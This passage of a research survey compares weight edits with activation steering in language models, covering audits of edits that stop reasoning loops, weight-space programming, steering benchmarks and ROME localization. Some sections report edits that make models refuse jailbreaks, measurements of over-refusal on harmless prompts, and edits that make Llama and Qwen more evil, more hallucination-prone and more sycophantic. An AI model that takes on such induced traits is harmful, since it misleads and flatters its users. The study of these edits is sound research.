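Yang and colleagues rebuilt the edit from the published weights and compared it with eight ways to change how the unedited model generates text. Two turn thinking off, with different length limits. The others raise the temperature (which makes unlikely tokens more probable), penalize repetition, make the end of thinking more probable, force an answer after 8,192 tokens, force one when a program detects a loop, or ask the model in the prompt not to repeat itself. The table shows some of the results.

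| | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Average tokens on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.6% | 13.7% | 30,900 |
| Higher temperature | 17.6% | 33.2% | 29,600 |
| Forced answer when a loop starts | 33.6% | 53.0% | 10,900 |
| End of thinking made more probable | 39.6% | 58.2% | 18,800 |
| Thinking off | 48.6% | 58.1% | 8,300 |
| Astra's edit | 51.7% | 67.6% | 21,900 |

Turning thinking off raises accuracy on MATH-500 by 41.0 points, which is 93 per cent of the 44.1 points gained from the edit. The share is 82 per cent on GSM8K and 56 per cent on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test.

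The edited and unedited models could still get similar scores by solving different problems. To check this, Yang and colleagues took the 426 MATH-500 problems on which the unedited model looped in all four attempts. They sampled the unedited model 32 more times on each problem, four times under each of the eight settings, and counted a problem as within its reach if any of those answers was finished and correct. Of the edited model's 747 correct answers on these problems, 97.7 per cent were to problems within the unedited model's reach. On GSM8K the figure was 99.3 per cent.

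The 97.7 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. As a check, the researchers fine-tuned the same small model on correct solutions written by Qwen3.5-9B, which is about eleven times larger. This should teach it something new, yet 97.2 to 97.4 per cent of its correct MATH-500 answers were also within reach. A more sensitive test looks only at the problems beyond reach, 101 in each benchmark, and counts how many a model solves in 32 attempts of its own:

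| | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, the eight settings again | 24 | 28 |
| Unedited model, thinking off | 55 | 59 |
| Astra's edit | 36 | 41 |
| Fine-tuned on the larger model's solutions | 44–52 | 72–73 |

On GSM8K, the fine-tuned models solved more of these problems than the unedited model did under any settings, so the test can detect an added ability there. The edited model solved fewer than the unedited model did with thinking off. On MATH-500, even the fine-tuned models solved no more than the unedited model did with thinking off, so the test could miss an added ability as large as theirs. Given 32 further attempts with thinking off, the unedited model also solved more than half of the problems labeled "beyond reach", so that label depends heavily on the number of attempts.

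### What the edit keeps

When given only one attempt, the edited model produced a finished, correct answer more often than the unedited model did at its best setting, by 3.1 percentage points on MATH-500, 9.3 on GSM8K and 8.6 on MMLU-Pro mathematics. The MATH-500 lead is within the variation between runs, since Takehi and colleagues measured 48.1 per cent for the same edited weights that scored 51.7 per cent in the audit.

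The edited model also writes much more text. With thinking off, the unedited model can answer a question four times and take the most common answer without using more tokens than the edited model uses for one answer. This voting method scored 56.1 per cent on MATH-500, better than the edited model, and tied with it on GSM8K. The edited model stayed 5.5 points ahead on MMLU-Pro mathematics, so voting can't always replace the edit.

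### Many edits stop the loops

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the same task and got a different edit. The edit, made with 50 batches of practice problems, changed only 6,144 weights and raised MATH-500 from 6.7 to 58.1 per cent. It makes "Wait" less probable and the end of thinking more probable. It also multiplies all the edited model's output scores by 0.68, which has nearly the same effect as raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.88. This rescaling alone raised MATH-500 to 20.9 per cent, about a quarter of the full gain, but it accounted for nearly all of the improvement in following instructions, from 22.2 to 54.2 per cent.

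Even the same editor finds different solutions. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Astra search three times for an edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B, and each search ended with a change to the last layer's MLP. One edit changed 1,023 weights and raised the model's MATH-500 score by 29.45 points. Another changed 1,037,572 weights and raised it by 5.00 points, and the third changed 1,981,083 weights and raised it by 27.30 points.

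An editor that can test its changes may find an edit by search, without fully understanding the weights, as Ahmed (2026) points out in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of an image classifier after changing the order of its ten outputs. Claude worked out which outputs belonged together, but it named the classes in their usual order and mislabeled every output it interpreted. The experiment tested reading weights rather than editing them, so it doesn't establish how Astra found its edit.

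Ordinary training finds an edit far faster. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, collected correct answers that Qwen3.5-0.8B had written with thinking off and put them in the format of thinking mode. Syed then trained only the weights with the largest gradients on these answers, which took 2 to 9 minutes. As a control, Syed trained the same number of randomly chosen weights. The table shows MATH-500 accuracy with thinking on and a limit of 4,096 tokens. The unedited model scored 15.4 per cent under these conditions.

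| Weights trained | Largest gradients | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39.0% | – |
| 1,398 | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| 139,750 | 45.5% | 43.4% |

Position matters for the smaller edit but hardly matters at about the size of Astra's edit, which limits what can be inferred from an edit's position about where a behaviour is stored. These edits mostly release an ability. The training answers came from the model itself. With thinking off, the unedited model already scored 41.0 per cent, and the edited models scored about the same.

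### A steering vector inside a weight edit

Of the 1,398 weights with the largest gradients, 888 lie in four matrix columns in the first three layers. Each column multiplies one channel (an entry of the layer's input), and these four channels barely change from token to token. One has a mean of −2.69 and a standard deviation of 0.07. Qwen3.5-0.8B has no biases in its linear layers, so changing these columns can take the place of changing a bias.

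To test this, Syed trained only the four columns, computed the average vector they added in each layer, and added those three vectors to the unedited model. On 96 problems, the model with the vectors scored 45.8 per cent, the model with the edited columns 42.7 and the unedited model 11.5. Fixed vectors matched the accuracy of the four-column edit, although the model finished fewer answers. It is unclear whether the other 510 weights in the larger edit work the same way, but they matter too, since they alone produced a higher score than the 888.

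Unlike a fixed vector, Astra's edit is stronger when the model is looping. The amount that its 64 neurons write along $u$ varies from token to token and is 40 to 56 per cent larger in looping answers than in finished ones.

The two edits also fail in opposite ways. Using Takehi and colleagues' limit of 32,768 tokens, Syed measured the share of answers that finished and the share of those that were correct. The score is the product of the two shares.

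| | Finished | Correct if finished | Score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit | 67.8% | 76.8% | 52.1% | 21,966 |
| 1,398 trained weights | 87.6% | 52.2% | 45.7% | 6,861 |
| Astra's edit plus 139,750 trained weights at half strength | 91.8% | 67.8% | 62.2% | 11,523 |

The trained edit makes the model stop early, while Astra's edit lets it think for so long that it often runs out of tokens. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Astra's edit scored 6.7 per cent and the 1,398 trained weights scored 39.5 per cent. The combination's score of 62.2 per cent is slightly inflated, because Syed tried three strengths on the test problems and this was the best, but quarter strength still gave 59.8 per cent.

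Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves the model's reasoning and that the trained edit makes the model stop once it is done. The audit by Yang and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that Astra's edit improves reasoning. On problems that both models finished, the edited model was no more accurate than the unedited model at a higher temperature or with a forced answer. Yang and colleagues did not test the combined edit, so it is still unknown whether that edit solves problems that the unedited model cannot.

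### When looping isn't the problem

If an edit only helps a model finish its answers, it should do little for a model that already finishes them. Takehi and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 270M, which reaches its length limit in only 8.5 per cent of answers. Its MATH-500 score was 6.8 per cent before editing and at most 7.7 per cent after. When Kundu repeated this with Claude, the score fell by 0.8 points, within the margin of error.

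Finishing more answers should also raise accuracy less when the finished answers are often wrong. On a set of medical exam questions, the unedited Qwen3.5-0.8B got 48.7 per cent of its finished answers right. Astra's edit raised its accuracy there by only 3.5 points, and a higher temperature alone raised it by 2.0.

Hu and colleagues also had Astra edit Qwen3.5-9B, which already scored 97.7 per cent on MATH-500 and so had almost no room to improve on that test. The model scored only 34.6 per cent on a harder medical test, but the best edit Astra found lowered this by 1.1 points. Astra's largest gain across seven benchmarks was 3.0 points, on scientific problems.

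Qwen3.5-0.8B can also process images, so researchers can test whether editing can teach it to read. In *Edits Without Abilities*, Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 edit the model for six tasks, including transcribing documents and handwriting. The edits mostly changed how the model writes and had little effect on what it reads.

For English documents, the model's first token often committed it to writing web-page code. An edit that corrected this choice cut the character error rate from 0.67 to 0.36. For English handwriting, the reference transcriptions put a space before each punctuation mark. An edit that added those spaces cut the word error rate from 0.35 to 0.20, but the character error rate barely moved, from 0.08 to 0.07, so the model had not become noticeably better at recognizing letters.

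Arabic handwriting was harder because the model reads the script poorly. Claude calculated that even perfectly boosting the model's most probable token would raise the average probability of the correct token only from 0.269 to 0.30. One edit reduced the character error rate from 0.82 to 0.66 by making the model write more consistently what it could already partly read. Another edit, made with a larger practice budget, increased the error rate to 0.90.

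Replies to visual mathematics problems were limited to 256 tokens, and about two-thirds reached the limit. Claude's edit shortened the replies, which raised the practice score by 4.3 points. But accuracy on a separate test fell from 24.8 to 17.1 per cent, because harder questions need more reasoning. So an edit that helps a model finish its replies can also reduce its ability.

### Writing a network from nothing

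A network whose weights are all zero has no ability to release, so an edit can only add one. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the source code of simple video games and asked it to write the weights of networks that play them, in a single reply and without running any code. Its network for Breakout scored 517, while a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning.

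Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated this three times and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. They note that the trained network was probably a weak baseline, since better-tuned training has reached about 679. They also tested whether Astra was reproducing a memorized network by asking it for networks to play mirrored and upside-down versions of the game, which exist nowhere else. The new networks averaged 515 on both versions, while the network for the standard game scored almost nothing on either.

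The written networks are essentially programs. Only 815 of the Breakout network's 20,486 weights are nonzero. The first layer computes where the ball will land, and the second moves the paddle there. Two language models separately translated the weights into Python, and both versions gave the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Writing the weights gave the network an ability that Astra already had. Astra's ordinary Python programs for these games scored higher than its networks.

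Writing weights can also add a program to an existing network. Kundu trained a network to drive a car up a steep hill, but it failed all 1,024 attempts. Claude changed 1.5 per cent of the network's weights so that it pushed the car in whichever direction the car was already moving, a standard solution to this task. In each of five trials, the edited network succeeded at least 99.9 per cent of the time. Another study, *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), used written weights to steer a real tractor.

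Larger models are harder to change this way. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for weight-space programming, found that language models can write working controllers from blank weights but still lack the precision to repair or compress large language models without severe collateral change.

Tasks without a short program are also difficult. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, and its three attempts averaged 49.6 per cent correct. Guessing would give about 10 per cent, so the weights added some new ability. But comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gave 82.0 per cent, and training a network of the same design on 60,000 examples gave 96.7 per cent.

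## Weight edits and activation steering measured side by side

Adding a steering vector while a chatbot runs, or changing its weights, can make it refuse dangerous requests more often. Both methods have an adjustable strength that heavily affects the results. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) steered the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 towards refusing jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They also measured the model's average accuracy on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions.

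| Steering strength | Jailbreaks refused | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 51.8% |
| 0.5 | 74.3% | 50.4% |
| 1.0 | 78.9% | 48.1% |
| 1.5 | 79.4% | 37.9% |
| 2.0 | 57.7% | 23.0% |

A researcher who tested steering only at a strength of 2 would conclude that it makes the model less safe. Choosing the strength by refusals alone would favour 1.5 over 1.0, gaining half a point in refusals but losing ten points in accuracy. A fair comparison therefore aims every method at the same behaviour, tunes each method's strength separately, and reports success and collateral change at the same strength.

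Side effects are hard to predict, so the choice of which ones to measure also matters. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) covers 67 behaviours in three language models. Steering towards one behaviour sometimes strengthened a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23 per cent of these effects.

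### Prompting as the standard to beat

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closest to meeting these conditions. They compared 23 methods, including LoRA, full fine-tuning and prompts written by another language model, on two sizes of Gemma 2. They tried a range of strengths for each adjustable method and plotted how clearly the answers expressed a chosen concept against the average of eleven kinds of damage, including losses in knowledge, mathematics, fluency and safety. No steering method expressed the concept more clearly than prompting did without also causing more damage.

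They also tested whether the changes carried over from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives results for the 2-billion-parameter model. The first four columns are changes on a scale from 0 to 2. The last column is the share of the overall improvement (concept, relevance and fluency combined) that remained in the other languages.

| | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Improvement kept |
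|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| Steering at every layer, with strength set token by token | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 68% |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |

LoRA and full fine-tuning kept more of their improvement than six of the nine steering methods with results in this test, but the best steering method kept about as much as LoRA. The full fine-tuning figures cover only 13 concepts, compared with 50 for the others. The simple vector kept its effect on the concept, but in the other languages it made answers much less relevant to the question.

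### One response curve for weights and vectors

Xu and colleagues, whose formula covers both weight changes and steering vectors, also tested whether the two behave alike. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B and one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, they trained an unrestricted change to the MLP's last matrix, a LoRA for the same matrix, and a constant vector. They multiplied each change by a strength $m$, which could be negative, and measured how the model's probabilities changed.

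They used pairs of opposite answers to the same request, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. If the model gives these answers probabilities $P_+$ and $P_-$, then

$$\text{preference}=\log\frac{P_+}{P_-},\qquad \text{utility}=\log\frac{P_++P_-}{1-P_+-P_-}$$

Preference measures how much more probable one sensible answer is than the other, and utility measures how probable the two are together. With probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, preference is 1.10 and utility is −3.18. If an overly strong change divides both by ten, preference stays at 1.10 but utility falls to −5.52. Utility is a rough measure of usefulness, since a model that writes an equally good review in other words also scores lower.

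All three kinds of change produced similar curves. Preference rises almost linearly for small $m$, then the curve bends and, at high strengths, flattens. Utility is highest near $m=0$ and declines in both directions before leveling off.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a model's activations on ordinary inputs stay close to a small region of the activation space, and that later layers work reliably only near that region. A small shift changes the model's preference without leaving the region, but a large one gives the later layers activations they can't handle. Let $D(m)$, between 0 and 1, stand for how well the later layers cope. The proposed curves are

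$$\text{preference}=(am+c)\,D(m)+b,\qquad \text{utility}=c'D(m)+b'$$

$$D(m)=\left(1+\frac{(m-m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

with separate values of $m_0$, $L$ and $p$ for positive and negative strengths. While $D$ is close to 1, preference follows a straight line. As $D$ shrinks, it cancels the gain from a larger $m$.

The researchers measured the response curves but assumed the region and its role in the decline. They chose this $D$ because it is smooth and convenient, and did not measure how far the activations had moved from any such region. The formulas fit most of the curves with an $R^2$ above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, but the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers, so it could fit many smooth curves.

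A harder test is to fit the formula on one set of examples and predict the preference curve for another. Averaged over three datasets, $R^2$ ranged from 0.53 to 0.88 for vectors, from 0.45 to 0.85 for LoRA, and from −3.79 to 0.27 for unrestricted weight changes. A negative value means the prediction was worse than a flat line at the average. All three seem to share the same general shape, but a curve fitted to a weight change can fail on new examples. Xu and colleagues suggest that changes whose effect depends on the input are more sensitive to which examples are tested.

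The training method affected scores more than the choice between editing weights and steering activations. The next table gives scores from 0 to 2 on AxBench, which tests whether ordinary answers express a chosen concept. Each score combines concept, relevance and fluency. The three trained changes all use the researchers' own method, which makes the wanted answer more probable than its opposite while keeping both probable.

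| | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Trained vector | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Trained LoRA | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Trained change to the whole matrix | 1.62 | 1.43 |

A trained vector of a few thousand numbers did at least as well as a trained change to a matrix with tens of millions. The small gaps between these two methods mean little, because the test had only eight questions for each of ten concepts. The gap between the trained and untrained vectors is much larger. An experiment that compares trained weights with a difference-of-means vector may therefore mainly measure the benefit of training.

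### From a steering vector to selected edits

Steering usually adds a vector regardless of which parts of the network produce the behaviour. Sun and colleagues use the vector to choose which parts to edit, and their method needs no training. They edit the output matrices of individual attention heads and the columns that individual MLP neurons write to the residual stream.

For each attention or MLP block, they compute a difference-of-means vector and scale it to length one, which gives $\hat v$. A component with matrix $W_i$ then gets the rank-one update

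$$\Delta W_i=\lambda_i\,\hat v\hat k_i^{\top},\qquad \hat k_i=\frac{W_i^{\top}\hat v}{\lVert W_i^{\top}\hat v\rVert}$$

Substituting $\hat k_i$ into the update gives

$$\Delta W_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lVert W_i^{\top}\hat v\rVert}\,\hat v\hat v^{\top}W_i$$

The edit therefore rescales the component's output along $\hat v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Astra's edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B has the same form.

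The size of each edit depends on $g_i$, the cosine between $\hat v$ and the component's output for its average input. Sun and colleagues choose the $\lambda_i$ that maximizes

$$g_i\lambda_i-\beta|\lambda_i|-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lambda_i^2$$

The first term rewards strengthening components that support the behaviour and weakening those that oppose it. The other two terms penalize large edits, with $\beta$ and $\gamma$ setting how heavily. Setting the derivative to zero on either side of $\lambda_i=0$ gives

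$$\lambda_i=\begin{cases}(g_i-\beta)/\gamma & \text{if } g_i>\beta\\ 0 & \text{if } -\beta\le g_i\le\beta\\ (g_i+\beta)/\gamma & \text{if } g_i<-\beta\end{cases}$$

With $\beta=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.3$, for example, components with a cosine between −0.2 and 0.2 get no edit. A cosine of 0.5 gives $\lambda_i=1$, and a cosine of −0.35 gives $\lambda_i=-0.5$. When the researchers removed this cutoff by setting $\beta$ to zero while editing Llama 3 8B for truthfulness, almost every component in the edited blocks changed, and the model's accuracy on all three sets of ordinary questions fell to zero.

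Steer2Edit compares its weight edits with three steering methods. RepEngineering adds a vector to every block's output, and Contrastive Activation Addition adds one vector a third of the way through the network. ODESteer uses a trained function to adapt the shift to the current activation. At matched accuracy on unrelated tasks, the weight edits outperformed the strongest of these methods by 17.2 per cent on refusing jailbreaks, 9.8 per cent on truthfulness and 12.2 per cent on shortening the model's reasoning.

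Some of these gains came with large losses in accuracy. On Llama 2 70B, Steer2Edit raised refusals to 97.0 per cent but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 51.8 to 35.7 per cent. On Qwen2.5-VL, a model that also processes images, refusals rose from 73.9 to 98.2 per cent, while accuracy fell only from 76.6 to 76.0 per cent.

A model can also score well on jailbreak tests by refusing almost everything. Sun and colleagues tested for this on Llama 2 7B with about 1,000 harmless prompts that look dangerous. The unedited model refused 60.1 per cent of them and the edited one 66.4 per cent. With about as many mistaken refusals, steering stopped 60.5 per cent of jailbreaks, while the edit stopped 88.1 per cent.

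Code that rescaled the same components' outputs along $\hat v$ while the model ran would produce the same answers, so these results don't show that weights are a better place to intervene than activations. The advantage must come from choosing the components and from making the shift depend on the input. Sun and colleagues also tested AUSteer, a steering method that selects individual activations. With AUSteer at its best compromise between refusal and accuracy, Llama 2 7B refused 77.2 per cent of jailbreaks with 30.2 per cent accuracy, while with Steer2Edit it refused 88.2 per cent with 28.0 per cent accuracy. As Sun and colleagues point out, the two methods select different components, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of editing weights instead of steering activations either.

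### Subtracting opposite fine-tunes

Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, get a weight direction from training. They fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then add the difference between the two sets of weights to the original:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\lambda(\theta_+-\theta_-)$$

Unlike an ordinary task vector, this difference leaves out any change common to both copies, such as a shift towards shorter answers.

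Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, compared this method with a steering vector, Steer2Edit, ordinary task vectors and a method of their own. Theirs turns a steering vector into a rank-one edit without training. If $\bar s$ is the steering vector scaled to length one, $\mu$ is the layer's average input, and the singular value decomposition of $W$ has singular values $\sigma_i$ and input directions $v_i$, the edit is

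$$\Delta W=\bar s\Big(\sum_i\operatorname{sign}(\mu^{\top}v_i)\,\sigma_iv_i\Big)^{\top}$$

Multiplying by $\mu$ gives $\bar s\sum_i\sigma_i|\mu^{\top}v_i|$, so the average input moves in the direction of the steering vector. Other inputs get a larger, smaller or reversed shift.

The researchers tried to make Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B more evil, more prone to hallucination and more sycophantic. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100. For each method, the table shows the setting with the highest trait score among those with a coherence score of at least 70. The last column is the average loss on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, across the six combinations of model and trait.

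| | Llama: evil | Llama: hallucination | Llama: sycophancy | Qwen: evil | Qwen: hallucination | Qwen: sycophancy | Points lost on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 14.1 | 61.5 | 63.9 | 8.6 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 2.8 |
| Steer2Edit | 26.7 | 89.3 | 81.4 | 5.0 | 94.2 | 50.4 | 6.6 |
| Training-free edit | 63.3 | 98.6 | 94.6 | 62.0 | 99.8 | 89.8 | 1.9 |
| Task vector | 95.6 | 94.5 | 89.6 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 60.1 | 3.8 |
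| Contrastive weights | 90.7 | 99.1 | 87.1 | 65.6 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 12.4 |

Contrastive weights produced a stronger trait than the steering vector in all six cases, though only barely for sycophancy in Qwen. They also reduced GSM8K accuracy the most, partly because the selection rule favours the strongest trait regardless of arithmetic performance. The reduction also depended on the trait. Making Llama more sycophantic did not reduce its GSM8K accuracy, while making it hallucinate lowered its score from 77.1 to 36.1 per cent.

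The researchers also tested the methods in reverse, on a version of the test where the unedited Llama scored 97.5 for hallucination. The contrastive edit reduced this to 3.3, while the steering vector reduced it only to 79.1. But the edited model solved only 0.3 per cent of the GSM8K problems. Its score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell only from 68.3 to 64.2, so checking only MMLU would have missed most of the damage.

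### Conflicting rankings

Perin and colleagues rank Steer2Edit lower than Sun and colleagues do. In their tests, Steer2Edit strengthened traits more than the steering vector in four of six cases, but it lowered MMLU scores by 4 to 8 points, while the steering vector lowered them by at most one. Steer2Edit was far better than the steering vector at suppressing traits in Llama, where it reduced the evil score from 95.4 to 0.1 and the steering vector reduced it only to 58.7. The two teams tested different behaviours and tuned the methods differently, and each found its own method best. Yang and colleagues' ranking is more credible because they did not test a method of their own, but they included neither Steer2Edit nor contrastive weights.

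The studies also disagree about LoRA. Xu and colleagues found that it worked about as well as a trained vector, and it was among the stronger methods in tests by Yang and colleagues. Sun and colleagues found that it barely changed refusals, truthfulness or reasoning length, possibly because they used rank one and trained only on a small set of examples of the wanted behaviour. Their full fine-tuning did change behaviour, with a trade-off similar to steering's.

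### Costs in practice

The extra computation depends mostly on whether a program has to calculate a new shift for each token. According to *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), adding a fixed vector takes almost no extra time, while a network that computes the shift makes generation 1.39 to 1.52 times slower. Editing an existing matrix adds no computation because the matrix stays the same size. Zhu and Khalili point out that an edited model also works with ordinary serving software. Steering is harder to add because fast serving systems are often built for a fixed sequence of computations, as Sun and colleagues note.

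A steering vector takes the least storage. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the vector has 4,096 numbers, a rank-8 LoRA has 65,536, and a full-matrix update has about 16.8 million. A rank-one edit needs only 8,192 if the editor saves its two factors instead of the edited matrix.

Turning off a steering vector immediately restores the original model, while exactly reversing a weight edit requires a saved copy of the change or of the original weights. Ostermann and colleagues note that researchers rarely test reversibility directly.

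Steering vectors can be added together, and so can the weight edits from Perin and colleagues' formula, but the combined effect is hard to predict. If two edits use the same average input $\mu$, their sum is exactly the edit for the sum of the two normalized steering vectors. Ostermann and colleagues consider the evidence on combining steering vectors mixed, because overlapping directions can interfere. Weight edits can interfere too, as the damage from thousands of successive factual edits showed.

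When a change should apply only sometimes, the better method depends on whether it should apply to particular customers or to particular requests. A server can use a different steering vector for each customer, or none, with a single stored model. It can do the same with LoRAs kept separate from the main weights, though this takes some extra computation. An edit merged into the weights applies to every customer, but its effect can depend on the content of a request, as with ROME's edit about the Space Needle.

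A company that publishes its model and wants every copy to refuse jailbreaks has to change the weights, since other people may not run its steering code. A company that runs the model itself and wants to adjust its behaviour for each customer has more reason to use steering, but Yang and colleagues' results suggest trying a prompt first.

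## What a successful edit shows about where a concept is stored

ROME can change one matrix in GPT-2 XL so that the model's output places the Space Needle in Paris but still places most other landmarks where it did before. Whether this shows that the edited layer had stored the Space Needle's location depends on what "stored" means, and people use the word in several ways.

### Four meanings of "stored here"

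Someone who claims that a layer stores the location of the Space Needle could mean any of the following:

- The layer carries the information, so someone could work out "Seattle" from its activations.
- Changing the layer is enough to change the model's answer.
- The model needs the layer to answer "Seattle".
- No other part of the model would do as well.

Suppose layers 5 and 9 of a model each add 3 points to the score for "Seattle", and "Paris" has 1 point from elsewhere. Disabling either layer alone still leaves "Seattle" ahead by 3 to 1, so neither layer is necessary on its own, though both store the fact. Layer 7 adds nothing to either score, but an editor can change the answer by making it add 10 points to "Paris". The fact is also present in the activations at layer 7, because the residual stream passes along what layer 5 wrote.

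Units can carry information about a concept without controlling it. When Bau and colleagues zeroed the units most correlated with watermarks in a church generator, some watermarks remained.

Which meaning matters depends on the purpose. To correct a fact, an editor only needs a site where a change is enough to correct it. Wang and Veitch (2025) point out in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that checking a model's truthfulness by monitoring a few of its components would require those components to be unique, or at least necessary.

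### The argument from editing

The usual argument goes like this:

1. A small change to layer $L$ changed what the model produces for a concept.
2. Little else changed.
3. Therefore layer $L$ had stored the concept.

A rank-one edit has few adjustable numbers, but it can change the matrix a lot. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's update nearly coincided with the largest term in the edited matrix's singular value decomposition. Such an edit also changes something narrower than a concept, since an edit about Pierre Curie should have almost no effect on questions that don't mention him.

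The lack of other changes doesn't show that the layer stored a fact about the Space Needle, because the update formula can explain it without one. How far the change carries over to another key $k$ depends on $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k$, which involves only the layer's inputs and not the old weights $W_0$. If the inputs for the Space Needle differ enough from those for other landmarks, the edit can be specific even if $W_0$ contained nothing about any of them. Oskin tested the role of $C^{-1}$ in a model with the GPT-2 architecture by replacing it with the identity matrix. The edit still brought the new word to rank 5 where it belonged, but everywhere else it promoted that word seventy times as far as the edit with $C^{-1}$ did.

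The conclusion therefore needs another premise, that a layer would not have accepted the edit unless it had already stored the concept.

### Writing into a spare unit

Oskin's experiment with a spare MLP unit tests this premise directly. In each layer, Oskin chose the unit with the smallest activation over a sample of text, so the model barely used it. The new association was between two common tokens, $A$ and $B$, drawn at random. Without training, Oskin set the unit's input weights from the average state that the layer receives when $A$ is the current token, and its output weights from the direction that raises the probability of $B$ at the model's output.

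The edit made $B$ the model's top prediction after $A$. Where $A$ didn't occur, the rank of $B$ barely changed, from 778 to 782. At twice the strength, the edit worked on nearly every trial and at every depth through layer 8 of the twelve-layer model.

Both premises of the argument hold here, since a small change at one site made the model write $B$ after $A$ and little else changed. But the conclusion that the site already stored the concept is false, because the unit was nearly inactive and the pair was random. An edit can therefore add a concept to a site that did not previously store it.

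ROME's formula doesn't require the edited layer to hold the old fact, even when the edit rewrites an association rather than adding one. The update adds the difference between the layer's current output and the desired one. If other layers produce the score for "Seattle", a large enough addition for "Paris" overrides it, as in the example with layer 7.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues didn't choose ROME's layer by editing alone. They used causal tracing, which looks for activations that can restore a fact after someone has disrupted the prompt. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe the procedure, which takes three runs of the model:

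1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations. In their example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The probability drops to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but overwrite the activation at one token $t$ and one layer $\ell$ with the saved one, $v_{t,\ell}$.

The tracing effect is the amount of probability that comes back:

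$$P(o\mid s_{\text{noise}},r,v_{t,\ell})-P(o\mid s_{\text{noise}},r)$$

Here $o$ is the true answer, $s_{\text{noise}}$ is the noisy subject and $r$ is the rest of the prompt. In practice, researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once, often five or ten.

Averaged over many facts, the effect for MLP layers was largest in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject. That is why ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default. But when Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts separately, the effect for many of them peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit successfully. Some peaks were at layers 1 to 3 and others at layers 16 to 20.

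Tracing shows that an activation carries enough information to restore the answer, but not that the layer's weights produced that information or that editing them is the best way to change it.

### Tracing doesn't predict where edits work

If ROME works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact. Hase and colleagues tested this fact by fact. They edited each of the 652 facts at nine layers of GPT-J, one layer at a time, and measured success as a share of the largest possible improvement:

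$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. At layer 6, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most layers the correlation was close to zero. The researchers then used regression to see how much of the variance in edit success they could predict.

| Information used | Variance explained |
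|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer except the last, so most of the variance in edit success is probably the gap between the last layer and the others. An edit at the last layer should fail for a reason unrelated to storage, because no attention layer follows to carry the change from the subject's last token to the end of the prompt. Success varied so little among the other layers that there was little for tracing to predict.

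Other tests in the same study are less exposed to this problem. Hase and colleagues also scored reworded prompts and neighbouring facts, and added MEMIT and two kinds of limited fine-tuning. They tried five editing tasks:

- replace the true answer with a false one
- restore the answer that the model gives when the subject is noisy
- erase the true answer
- make the true answer more probable
- make the model give the true answer even when the subject is noisy, which they call Fact Forcing

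Across the combinations of task and method, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5 per cent of the variance in edit success. Adding the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more, though much of the variance was left to explain. Even erasing a fact worked no better in the layers where tracing had located it.

Tracing helped most in Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where it added about 3 points, compared with about 1.5 in the other experiments. Fact Forcing is the task most like tracing, because both involve recovering the true answer from a noisy subject. The effect is statistically significant, but an editor would still do better to ignore the tracing results and always pick an early-to-middle layer.

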